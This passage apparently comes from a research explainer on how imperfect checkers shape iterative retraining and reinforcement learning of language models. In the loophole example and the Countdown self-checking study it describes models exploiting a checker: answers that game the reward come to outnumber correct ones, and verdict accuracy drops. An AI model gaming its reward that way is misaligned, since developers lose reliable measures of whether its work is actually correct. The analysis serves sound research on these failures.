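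A poor checker can therefore make a correct answer dominant even when it starts in the minority, which a majority vote cannot do. Suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of 20%, and the developer refits the model to a very large number of accepted answers each round. With the same checker, each round multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. Its probability rises to 47%, 75% and 91% over three rounds.

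The assumption about errors matters, though. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are correct and 39% are ordinary mistakes, and that the checker accepts each kind at the same rate as before. The remaining 1% exploit a loophole, and the checker always accepts them. J is 0.48 at the start, so the checker looks reliable. But each refit multiplies the ratio of loophole answers to correct ones by 1/0.7, or 1.43, and after 12 rounds the loophole answers outnumber the correct ones. By then almost no ordinary mistakes are left, and J has fallen to −0.3. A developer who measures the checker's errors only before training will miss this decline.

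Biased checkers cause a similar problem when the predictions are numbers. If the true value is 10 and a checker accepts only predictions close to 12, a model that starts at 20 improves until it settles at an error of 2, while a model that starts at 11 only gets worse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) likewise finds that imperfect checkers can help retraining in the short term, but that the long-run result depends on the checkers' quality.

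### When the model checks itself

A majority vote is a kind of checker. With two possible answers and a very large group, the vote accepts every copy of the leading answer and rejects every copy of the other. J is then 1 on questions where the correct answer leads and −1 where it does not.

Asking the model to judge a finished answer can work better, because judging may require a different and easier skill. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. After the model wrote a solution, they prompted it again to say whether the solution was correct and used its verdict as the reward. Both models reached higher accuracy than with the mean log-probability reward.

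The accuracy of the verdicts fell until around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting the checker. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. The smaller base model improved with one wording of the second prompt but not with the other. A version of the same model trained to follow instructions improved with both, from above 60% to above 80%.

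He and colleagues classify this reward as external, but the solver and the checker share the same weights, so training one can change the errors of the other. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the value of an independent checker than for the claim that checking is easier than solving. Countdown is also especially well suited to self-checking, because checking a solution takes only a few steps of arithmetic. When a model judges a long argument in ordinary language, it may miss the same kinds of errors it makes when writing one.

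Even a perfect checker can only select from the answers it receives. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1% and the model writes eight solutions, all eight are wrong more than 99% of the time, so they earn the same reward and GRPO makes no update. Exploration early in training can keep such answers from becoming so rare, but it cannot supply knowledge that the model never had. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a way around this. A strong outside labeller writes the answers, the developer adds them to all the earlier labelled data, and each round restarts from the same base model. Such a loop can go beyond what its first model knew, but the quality of the labeller's answers limits how far.
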